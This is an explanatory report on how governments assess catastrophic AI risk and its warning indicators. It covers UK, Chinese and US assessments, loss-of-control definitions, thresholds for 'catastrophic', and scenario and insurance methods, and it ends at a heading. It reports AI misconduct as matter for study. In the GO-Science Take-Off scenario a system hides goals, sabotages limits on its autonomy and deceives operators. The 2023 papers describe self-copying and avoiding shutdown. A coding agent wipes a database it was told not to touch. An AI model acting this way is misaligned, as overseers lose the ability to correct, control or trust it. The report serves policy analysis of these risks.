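# Public government assessments of catastrophic AI risk and its early warning indicators

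## What a public assessment of catastrophic AI risk contains

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had the AI Security Institute (AISI) publish a letter from its directors warning him about where AI was heading. AISI is the government body that tests advanced AI systems. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. In one of those parts, the directors said AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, a belief they called highly uncertain.

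A public assessment of catastrophic AI risk is a document in which a government, or a group of experts working for one, explains how AI could cause very large harm and what signs would show that such harm is approaching. Most cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Britain published its first papers in 2023, and its AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November of that year, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. The United States, China and groups of governments acting together have since produced assessments too.

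### Five terms and one power grid

A *risk pathway* is the chain of steps that leads from an AI system's abilities to deaths. For example, a hostile group might use AI to black out a region's electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 guide for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, covers the early steps. AI tools speed up an attacker's work, from scouting a network to writing code that exploits a flaw in it, reducing the time, money and skill an attack needs. AI can also write deceptive messages for individual employees, giving attackers another way in. Once the attackers reach the controls, the power supply fails, and the failure spreads to water pumps, payment systems and hospitals. If the blackout comes during an international crisis, a government may misread its origin and retaliate.

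Laying out each step in the chain shows officials where to look and where to intervene. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, written for British policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) used "pathway" more loosely, to mean a stage of an AI system's life at which danger enters: design and training, first deployment, or long-term spread through society. They also wanted the government to rule out autonomous AI agents in functions such as power supply. That would close a different route to the same blackout, in which an AI system running the grid causes it by accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is closer to the sense used here, and traces six risks step by step from hazard to harm.

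A *warning indicator* is something observable, chosen in advance, whose change suggests that a pathway is advancing. For the grid, one candidate is the length of the hacking tasks that AI completes on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI at first found this length doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. That raises annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to more than 5. Another candidate is the number of AI-assisted attacks that victims report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more such reports in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

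Neither measure is enough alone. Task length gives early warning, but a model that breaks into a test network may still fail against a real utility whose staff are watching. This difference between test results and real-world performance is called the *evaluation gap*. Counts of reported attacks reflect real events, but they lag behind them and depend on victims noticing that AI was involved and choosing to report it.

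A *threshold* is the indicator value at which someone has agreed to act. For instance, an energy regulator might announce that once any AI model can take over a replica of a grid control room unaided, operators will have thirty days to cut remote access to real control rooms. The Federation of American Scientists recommends linking indicators to decision points in this way so that policy lags less behind capability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose the same for AI research automation, the use of AI to develop AI. They recommend specifying beforehand the level at which severe risk becomes likely, and giving companies that pass it reasons to move resources away from the riskiest research.

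Agreeing on the number is only part of the work. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), asks who should watch for each sign and who decides whether a risk is worth taking. Its possible indicators range from computing power to job losses and lawsuits. It calls for setting the thresholds early because people get used to a situation that worsens slowly.

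*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured something close to it. AISI reports on its website that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the hacking performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability on the day of its release, grid operators have roughly four to seven months before attackers can get a similar ability without the developer's safeguards. Testing, publication and repairs must all happen in that time. For some pathways there may be no lead time at all. AISI has warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a summary of reporting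 by Politico.

### The main families of pathway

The grid attack is a case of *misuse*, in which people use AI to cause mass harm with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In *loss of control*, the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour. *Concentration of power* covers ways a company, a government or a small group could use AI to gain a dominance that others can no longer check.

Real cases will fall into more than one of these families. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, separates deliberate use of AI as a weapon from dangerous capabilities as such, but says that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. AI research automation contributes to the risks in every family. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, describes how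 automation could produce the abilities needed for cyber or biological attacks sooner, and could outpace the work of measuring those abilities and testing safeguards.

Concentration of power is the hardest of these to monitor. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is distributed as it is today because economies and states need human labour, thought and consent. As AI replaces each of these, people lose some of the influence they have through strikes, consumer choice and votes. This could happen without any visible incident or death, so a government that counts accidents and casualties could miss it.

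### Why loss of control needs an operational definition

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An official who must decide whether a particular malfunction qualifies also needs an operational definition, which specifies which observations count as loss of control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions that came from the broadest consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by many governments, adds the condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions classify some real cases differently. For example, a coding system wiped a company's production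 database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's definition, because people easily regained control.

An agency that applied the broad wording strictly would announce losses of control every week, and the public would soon stop listening. One that applied the narrow wording would dismiss the smaller failures that came first, and might record nothing until recovery was nearly impossible. Stix and colleagues worry that without settled wording, an agency could make both mistakes, raising false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control and missing early signs of the real thing. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers incidents in which loss of control causes death or injury, but does not define "loss of control".

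Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. *Deviation* covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a 2011 American risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. *Bounded* loss of control is worse, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

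The scale is more useful for sorting events than for giving warning, because damage is known only afterwards. For warning, an agency would do better to count something it can observe sooner, such as the share of test runs in which a system continues after an order to stop. The scale has two dimensions, severity and persistence, but the researchers used the same damage estimate for both, so in practice each scenario has one number. The 2011 assessment used a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a $500 million grid failure could be a national-level event by that standard but only a deviation on the new scale.

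### How large is "catastrophic"?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as "catastrophic." Saeri and colleagues set one for their survey, and California's legislators wrote one into SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The US Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* use other thresholds for the probabilities they collected from experts.

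| Where the cut-off appears | People | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident of a listed kind |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | An AI-driven event before the end of 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | Or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation |
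| Institute for Security and Technology | At least 10 million dead | None | By 2050 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | None | None | Significant harm or setback to human civilisation, worldwide |

An accident that killed 60 people would be large enough to meet the Californian definition, but it would rank only as "substantial" on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, below "severe" and "catastrophic". The Californian threshold was negotiated. It was 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill and is 50 in the final law.

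The amount of damage treated as equivalent to one death also varies widely. Dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, $20 million in SB 53 (which counts serious injuries with deaths), and $2 billion for the Forecasting Research Institute. Nobody intended these ratios as prices, but they mean that an event can easily exceed one threshold and fall far short of the other, and that two experts who give the same probability may have quite different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which they placed level with a million deaths, might belong nearer a hundred million.

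SB 53 covers an incident only if it is large enough and involves one of three things: an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A blackout caused by hackers who closely directed an AI tool would seem to fall outside all three, even if it killed many people.

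Congress, by contrast, set no numerical threshold. Its definition could cover almost any global disaster, and its examples include threats from emerging technologies, but nobody could use it to determine whether a particular event qualified.

The headline probabilities depend on these choices. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance of an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 40% of respondents put the chance of 10 million deaths by the same year at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts were answering different questions, so they may disagree less than they appear to.

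### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

The cut-off also affects how far anyone should trust a warning. Take an indicator that fires in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe really is on its way and in 10% of the cases where none is. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe, before anyone looks at the indicator, is 2%. In 1,000 such situations, 20 are heading for catastrophe and the indicator fires in 18 of them. It also fires in 98 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are true:

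P(catastrophe given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

About five in six alarms are false, even though the indicator looks accurate. If it caught every true case, the share of alarms that are correct would still rise only to 17%. Reducing the share of negative cases that trigger an alarm from 10% to just under 2% would help much more, making an alarm as likely to be right as wrong. An alarm from a second indicator of the same quality would raise the probability of a true case to about 62%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two tests of the same model by the same laboratory may well make the same errors.

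A 16% chance of harm can still justify action. A precaution that would prevent the harm entirely is worth taking if it costs less than about a sixth of the damage. Acting on such warnings is politically difficult because even a government that does so sensibly will look wrong about five times out of six.

The result reverses with a looser cut-off. If we start from the median expert's 62% for the 50-death event, the same alarm raises the probability to about 94%. But nobody knows the true values of the 90% and 10% rates for AI. Storm forecasters can check past warnings against past storms, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes against which to test an indicator. An assessment therefore has to rest on argument about pathways as well as on measurement, and readers need to be able to examine the argument.

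### What to ask of each document

How far they can do so depends partly on who wrote the assessment. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report is a government's own assessment, in which officials ran the tests, drew the conclusions and are accountable for both. Other assessments are commissioned. In the 2022 Act, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate one with senior officials from across the government. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* describes the result as an expert assessment that the department then published. Outside experts can be blunter than officials, but ministers also find it easier to ignore their findings.

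It also matters whether a document was public from the start. Some published texts are public versions of secret ones, so readers see only what someone else selected. SB 53 partly addresses this for companies by requiring a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to describe, as far as security allows, what kind of material it removed and why. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is a different case, because it was advice addressed to one reader, who then chose to release it.

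Four questions apply to every assessment: who wrote it and whom they answer to; what data they used (their own tests, company figures, records of real incidents or expert opinion); what they withheld and whether they said so; and who acted on it. The last is the hardest to answer. For example, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI on the day the letter came out, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he had also spoken to the heads of two AI companies that weekend. The dates alone cannot show whether the letter or those conversations prompted him to act.

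## Official accounts of how harm could arise: Britain's frontier AI papers and China's safety framework

In October 2023, three years before Burnham released his letter, Rishi Sunak's government published its own account of how frontier AI could cause harm. This was a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK Government's accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the account was the first official British report on the subject, and its sources included intelligence assessments. The government published the conclusions but not those assessments.

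The UK Government produced three papers. The main one, *Frontier AI*, covered capabilities and risks in general. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* looked ahead to 2030 and came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* looked only as far as 2025. Officials presented the main paper as a basis for discussion, not as government policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about such forecasts. Officials said the text did not represent the experts' views.

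### Misuse and loss of control in the 2023 papers

Officials wrote that frontier AI would almost certainly keep lowering the barriers to misuse for less sophisticated attackers, but they were less sure by how much. The models of 2023 could help somewhat with obtaining dangerous materials and designing experiments. Nobody knew whether they helped more than a search engine, because the studies had not compared the two. Hands-on laboratory work also remained a serious obstacle. AI already saved skilled hackers time, but its frequent errors limited how much it could help beginners. Officials expected cyberattacks to become faster and larger. They thought defenders might fall behind for a while, since finding and fixing flaws could require better models than existed. In Annex B, the UK Government forecast that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly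 new ones.

The account of loss of control was more speculative but more carefully structured. The UK Government described two routes. On the gradual route, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking control back becomes too costly or too risky. This can happen without any AI system resisting human control. Officials compared it to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people see it coming.

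On the active route, an AI system itself works to reduce human control. The paper said this requires both a disposition to act that way, either because someone instructs the system to or because training has given it goals its developers did not intend, and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. Officials named three relevant capabilities: manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, and copying itself and adapting without help. Even a system with all of these would cause a catastrophe only if it had, or could gain, control over something of great consequence, such as military or financial systems. In Annex A, the UK Government gave a similar list for an existential threat, meaning one to humanity's survival or future. AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, take control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

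This breakdown is the most durable part of the 2023 papers because people can investigate each condition separately, and this route to harm requires all of them. But the conditions affect one another. Officials pointed out that a system that seeks more influence can gain it more easily if people have already given the system a great deal.

The papers recorded disagreement about almost every step. Experts disputed how much AI would add to biological risk. Many thought loss of control was very unlikely, and some thought discussing it drew attention away from harms already under way. Others feared that loss of control could be permanent and catastrophic. When GO-Science asked experts when AI might match people across most tasks, their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science warned that many of those who expected this soon had a commercial interest in saying so, and that independent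 researchers generally could not inspect the systems.

Many experts considered an existential threat from AI highly unlikely, but GO-Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule one out. This is a weak claim, since evidence seldom rules anything out. It gave ministers a reason to keep looking at the problem but didn't help them decide how much to spend on it.

The 2023 statements about capability are now out of date. Officials wrote then that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) often got stuck in loops, and that no system could survive and spread on its own. By February 2026, according to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

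The 2023 papers came closest to warning indicators in Annex A, which listed six abilities that more general systems would need: better memory, planning, accuracy, autonomy, understanding of the physical world, and some capacity to improve themselves after release. GO-Science suggested finding measures for these abilities so that someone could watch for worrying developments, but it set no thresholds and assigned nobody to do the monitoring. It also listed obstacles, including the pace of change, secrecy about training data and disagreement over how to measure progress.

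The papers did not lead quickly to legislation. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* also reported in its headline the government's position that it would not "rush to regulate".

### How GO-Science builds scenarios

Annex A also contained five short stories about the world in 2030. GO-Science explained how it had made them in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a fuller report that it had promised "shortly" in Annex A. The report is dated January 2024 but did not become public until April 2025.

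The work began with a list of 27 things that were important for the future of AI and hard to foresee. GO-Science grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible worlds. The team compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded the worlds whose outcomes did not fit together, which left 13. Experts voted on these to find the five most varied and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

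The vote is the least systematic step. Experts may choose the scenarios they already worry about, and a plan built on those will be lopsided. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note, for example, that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country needed. They prefer to choose a few yes-or-no questions beforehand, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for every combination of answers.

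GO-Science attached no probabilities to its scenarios, and in 2026 it stated that estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work. It explained that scenarios are meant for situations in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and more data or calculation will not resolve the uncertainty. Probabilities would be hard to interpret in any case. The scenarios overlap, and the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the British government introduces no new policies, so that officials can test policies against them, although GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

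People still judge likelihood when scenarios come without probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it kept only the three that assume high AI capability, describing them as the most relevant for testing its policies. In effect, it decided that a slowdown in AI was not worth planning for, without anyone having to estimate how likely one was or defend that judgement.

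### What changed between 2023 and 2026

GO-Science developed the new set with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published it in June 2026. It kept the method but rewrote the evidence and the stories. It also made job losses a sixth critical uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and changed "safety" to "security". The table gives the scores for capability and for safety or security, where 5 means most capable or most secure.

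| 2023 scenario | Capability / safety | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability / security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 / 4 | Slow Burn | 1 / 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 / 2 | Open Frontier | 1 / 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 / 5 | Transformation Economy | 3 / 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 / 4 | Take-Off | 5 / 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 / 1 | Merged into Take-Off | – |
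| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3 / 5 |

The capability scores look lower in 2026 because the scale has changed. A score of 1 now means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. In AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario most pessimistic about progress, AI in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. Real systems had already passed that level by 2026. In Slow Burn, the successor to AI Disappoints, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

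The treatment of loss of control changed most. In the Knife's Edge story of 2023, a company launches a system so general that nobody can test it fully, and evaluators suspect that it may be hiding something. In Take-Off, the leading system does have hidden goals, acquired in training, of resisting control and gaining influence. Its operators, racing against rivals, dismiss the warning signs and put it in charge of critical systems, where it quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. Automated AI research drives the story by setting off rapid recursive improvement. GO-Science also strengthened its general findings. In 2023, it said that nobody could rule out an existential threat. In 2026, it listed as a key finding that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm if governments did not intervene.

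It also added a fairly hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, in which safety research succeeds and most people keep their jobs. This gives planners an outcome to aim for. In 2023 the team had deliberately excluded largely benign futures because most experts thought good outcomes would need new policies.

Two weaknesses matter for early warning. First, the security score combines misuse with loss of control, so a country where criminals widely use AI could receive the same score as one that has lost control of its AI. Second, the scenarios are grouped by whether progress slows, continues or speeds up compared with current trends, but GO-Science gave two different figures for the trend. According to its introduction, the length of software tasks that AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three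 months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced only a tenfold increase over the same period. If progress settled at a doubling every seven months, readers could conclude either that AI was on trend or that it had slowed sharply, depending on which figure they used.

GO-Science wrote that the scenarios could help provide early warnings, but it did not list indicators. Instead, it advised policy teams to ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching.

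Mengesha and colleagues make the related complaint that the set describes possible worlds without working out what a government must be able to do in them. They would start from an event, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. Every event in their collection could happen in at least two of the five GO-Science worlds, although most suited Take-Off better than Slow Burn. If that holds up, officials can prepare for many of these events without first agreeing on which world to expect. The evidence is thin so far, because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none more than twice.

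### China's framework

China's nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 2.0 in September 2025. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It is a guide to managing risk and contains no test results or forecasts.

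The Chinese framework sorts risks by where the fault lies, whereas the British papers sorted them by how the harm comes about. *Inherent* risks lie in the technology and, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, arise from models and algorithms, data, or AI systems. *Application* risks come from use and may be cyberspace, real-world, cognitive or ethical. Version 2.0 added a class for AI's wider effects on society, such as those on employment. This sorting helps to decide who should fix a problem, but it is less useful for anticipating a disaster, because one disaster can cross several classes. For example, a blackout caused by a hijacked AI system would involve a flaw in the model, an attack in cyberspace and damage in the real world.

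Version 2.0 of China's safety framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles, so the Chinese and British governments both take the danger seriously enough to name it in official documents. For monitoring, the framework proposes grading AI systems by their setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use. Officials can use these criteria to identify which systems deserve more attention, but the framework does not tie them to thresholds.

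### From a story to a pathway

The 2025 paper on pathway modelling offers a method for turning a scenario into a pathway, which an agency has to do before it can monitor the scenario. The method identifies a *hazard* (the source of harm), an *event* (what happens when someone or something releases the hazard) and a *consequence*, then maps the causes that connect them. The paper covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

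For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper treats the capability as a hazard, not yet a harm, because the same knowledge serves medical research. The table applies this outline to a biological attack. Its two middle steps draw on the obstacles that British officials described in 2023, and its indicators are illustrative.

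| Step | Possible indicator | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model has dangerous biological capabilities (hazard) | Tests comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine | Success on paper may not carry over to a laboratory |
| An attacker obtains a version without working safeguards | Release of an open-weight model with the same capabilities; how quickly testers defeat the safeguards of closed ones | Private use of a downloaded model leaves little trace |
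| The attacker gets materials and does the practical work | Suspicious orders that suppliers report | Suppliers see only what people order from them |
| Someone releases the agent (event) | Unusual illness in hospitals or wastewater | The attack has already happened |
| Many people fall ill or die (consequence) | Casualty figures | No lead time remains |

Indicators lower in the table are more certain but give less lead time. An agency that watched only the first row would raise many false alarms, since most models with dangerous knowledge will never contribute to an attack. An agency that waited for the fourth row could only limit the damage. The second row may offer the best compromise, because a release is public, dated, and hard to reverse.

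The paper also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, and it describes this one as intentional and linear, with one step leading to the next. It labels the reach of the consequences "internalized", which it defines as falling mainly on those directly involved in the activity, but that does not fit an attack on the public.

Many pathways to harm are not linear. The paper gives the example of a tightly run supply chain, where a small disruption can set off a collapse even though every part is working as intended. In such cases, an agency would do better to track general conditions, such as remaining spare capacity, than to watch any single link.

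Warning signs can also be hard to interpret when a system deceives its operators, as in Take-Off. In the story, a leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, staff can no longer follow its reasoning, and managers approve almost everything it recommends. An agency could count attempts at copying, test whether people can still read a system's reasoning, and record how often managers overrule it. But the deception in the story makes incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work, so fewer incidents could mean that the system has become safer or that it has become better at hiding. The overruling rate is more reliable because it measures the behaviour of managers, who have no reason to conceal it.

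### Adding insurers to the storytellers

A pathway does not show how much harm to expect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating this by pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, who price risks.

Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from terrorism insurance. Under an American federal programme, officials sent insurers a description of a radioactive car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. No such attack had ever happened there, but the insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues want permanent teams to write equally detailed scenarios about AI. Underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, decision-makers would combine the results, and the process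 would repeat.

They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. If AI accidents have happened once every 50 years and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Suppose a scenario team then thinks of a disaster that nobody has seen, and underwriters judge that it would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $1 trillion. That scenario adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, five times as much as everything in the historical record, and an analyst who relied only on past events would have counted it as zero.

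Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round of writing moves some from the third group to the second. They point out that drug regulators rarely face this problem, because doctors know what liver damage looks like and need to learn only how often a new medicine causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

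The proposal could also calm exaggerated fears. A detailed story about AI taking over is easier to assess than a vague one because it sets out specific steps, and an underwriter can give the whole story a lower probability if several of them are implausible. For this to work, the writers and underwriters have to remain independent. Otherwise, the underwriters may give a story a high probability simply because it is vivid.

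The method has considerable limits. The paper accepts that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, since no team can write down what none of its members can imagine. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked to estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. For AI, likelihood is harder to estimate than cost, and underwriters have no record of past claims to guide them. The simple model treats losses as independent, but thousands of businesses may run the same AI model and suffer from the same fault on the same day. More elaborate models can allow for this if someone can estimate how closely the failures are linked. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. An underwriter can price the contamination of a city centre, but not a population's permanent loss of its say in how it is governed.

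The method would therefore be most useful for misuse and accidents in particular places, such as the blackout or the biological attack, where insurers already understand the damage, but even these estimates would need frequent revision. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND study in which experts played terrorists planning a biological attack and found that AI made little difference to their plans. That result applied to the models of the time, so insurance prices based on it would soon have been out of date.

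### The Alan Turing Institute's report of September 2026

In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the institute names five priority threats: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. All five appear in some form in the British government's 2023 papers. The institute lists misalignment separately from loss of control, which fits the older distinction between what a system is disposed to do and whether it succeeds in doing it.

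The tone has changed far more than the list of risks. In 2023, officials reported that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within twenty years. The Turing researchers think AI could exceed people at every cognitive task within five years. They also report broad agreement that catastrophe is a realistic possibility in the short to medium term. Experts who agree on that can still differ greatly about how likely it is, so the old disagreement may have narrowed less than the wording suggests.

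The Turing institute also asks for more than the 2023 papers did, including binding rules, international testing, and checks that cover the people and organisations around an AI system as well as the model. It argues that developers must deliberately build systems that others can monitor. GO-Science had made the ability to avoid being switched off a condition for an AI system to pose an existential threat. The institute returns to this condition, writing that the "kill switch" is still a metaphor and not proven engineering. Scientists have yet to establish whether people can safely shut down systems already in use, and what evidence would prove it.

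## Ranking AI beside other disasters: the US catastrophic risk assessment and the UK National Risk Register

GO-Science's scenarios deal with AI alone, but governments also have to decide how much attention AI deserves next to pandemics, wars and floods. The United States and Britain have each published a comparison of such dangers. The American assessment includes AI but gives it no probability. British officials put AI in a separate analysis rather than on the chart where they rank sudden emergencies.

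### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. It required a report to four congressional committees within a year, and another every ten years. The report must estimate the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, and forecast whether the danger will rise or fall significantly in the next ten. Officials must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. They must also list even very unlikely threats and explain what limited their assessment. The U.S. Code calls for separate estimates for individual threats only where these are "reasonably feasible and credible", so the report could omit a number for AI.

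The Act also requires the Department of Homeland Security to add an annex to federal emergency plans on how to protect civilians and meet their basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that critical infrastructure has failed at several levels, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces can do little to help. Because none of these assumptions depends on the cause of the disaster, planners could prepare for some effects of an AI catastrophe without first agreeing on how likely one is. Within a year of adding the annex, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must test the strategy in an exercise, and a report on the results must reach Congress within another year.

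### How the RAND researchers compared six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the analysis to a research centre that RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs for the department. The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. RAND announced the public assessment about ten months later, in its newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*.

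Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, asked the same questions about each hazard: what drives it, how likely it is, what it could do, how good the evidence is, and what might reduce it. They judged consequences by deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and reduced human capability, which includes the loss of bodily health or of control over one's surroundings. Their scale for deaths runs from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more" within a few years. For the other three categories, they considered how severe the harm would be, how far it would spread, and whether it would last for months, decades or centuries.

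The US catastrophic risk assessment covers more than deaths because a disaster might kill relatively few people and still bring government and society to a halt. This matters for AI because one outcome the assessment considers is people losing power over their own affairs. But it deliberately does not define reduced human capability precisely, so two readers could rate the same AI outcome very differently.

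Likelihood was harder to compare, as the entries from their summary show.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, less clear when, where and with what global effects |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
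| Nuclear war | From negligible to above 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

The geological figures imply a chance of about 0.2% for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0003% for the large asteroid over the 30-year period in the Act, but there is no comparable figure for AI.

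Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. First, there is too little evidence to estimate probabilities for several of the hazards, and the researchers expected to have low confidence in any estimate for a very new risk, even one based on systematically questioning experts. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would obscure more than it showed. For example, an asteroid's orbit follows physical laws, while people's decisions can change the chance of nuclear war within hours. The researchers preferred to describe how each hazard leads to harm, which shows which steps are well understood and where someone could intervene.

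They also warned against reading low confidence as low probability. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily raise or lower the estimate. Readers of a comparative table can forget this, because an empty cell next to "once in 15,000 years" looks like a smaller risk.

### The verdict on AI

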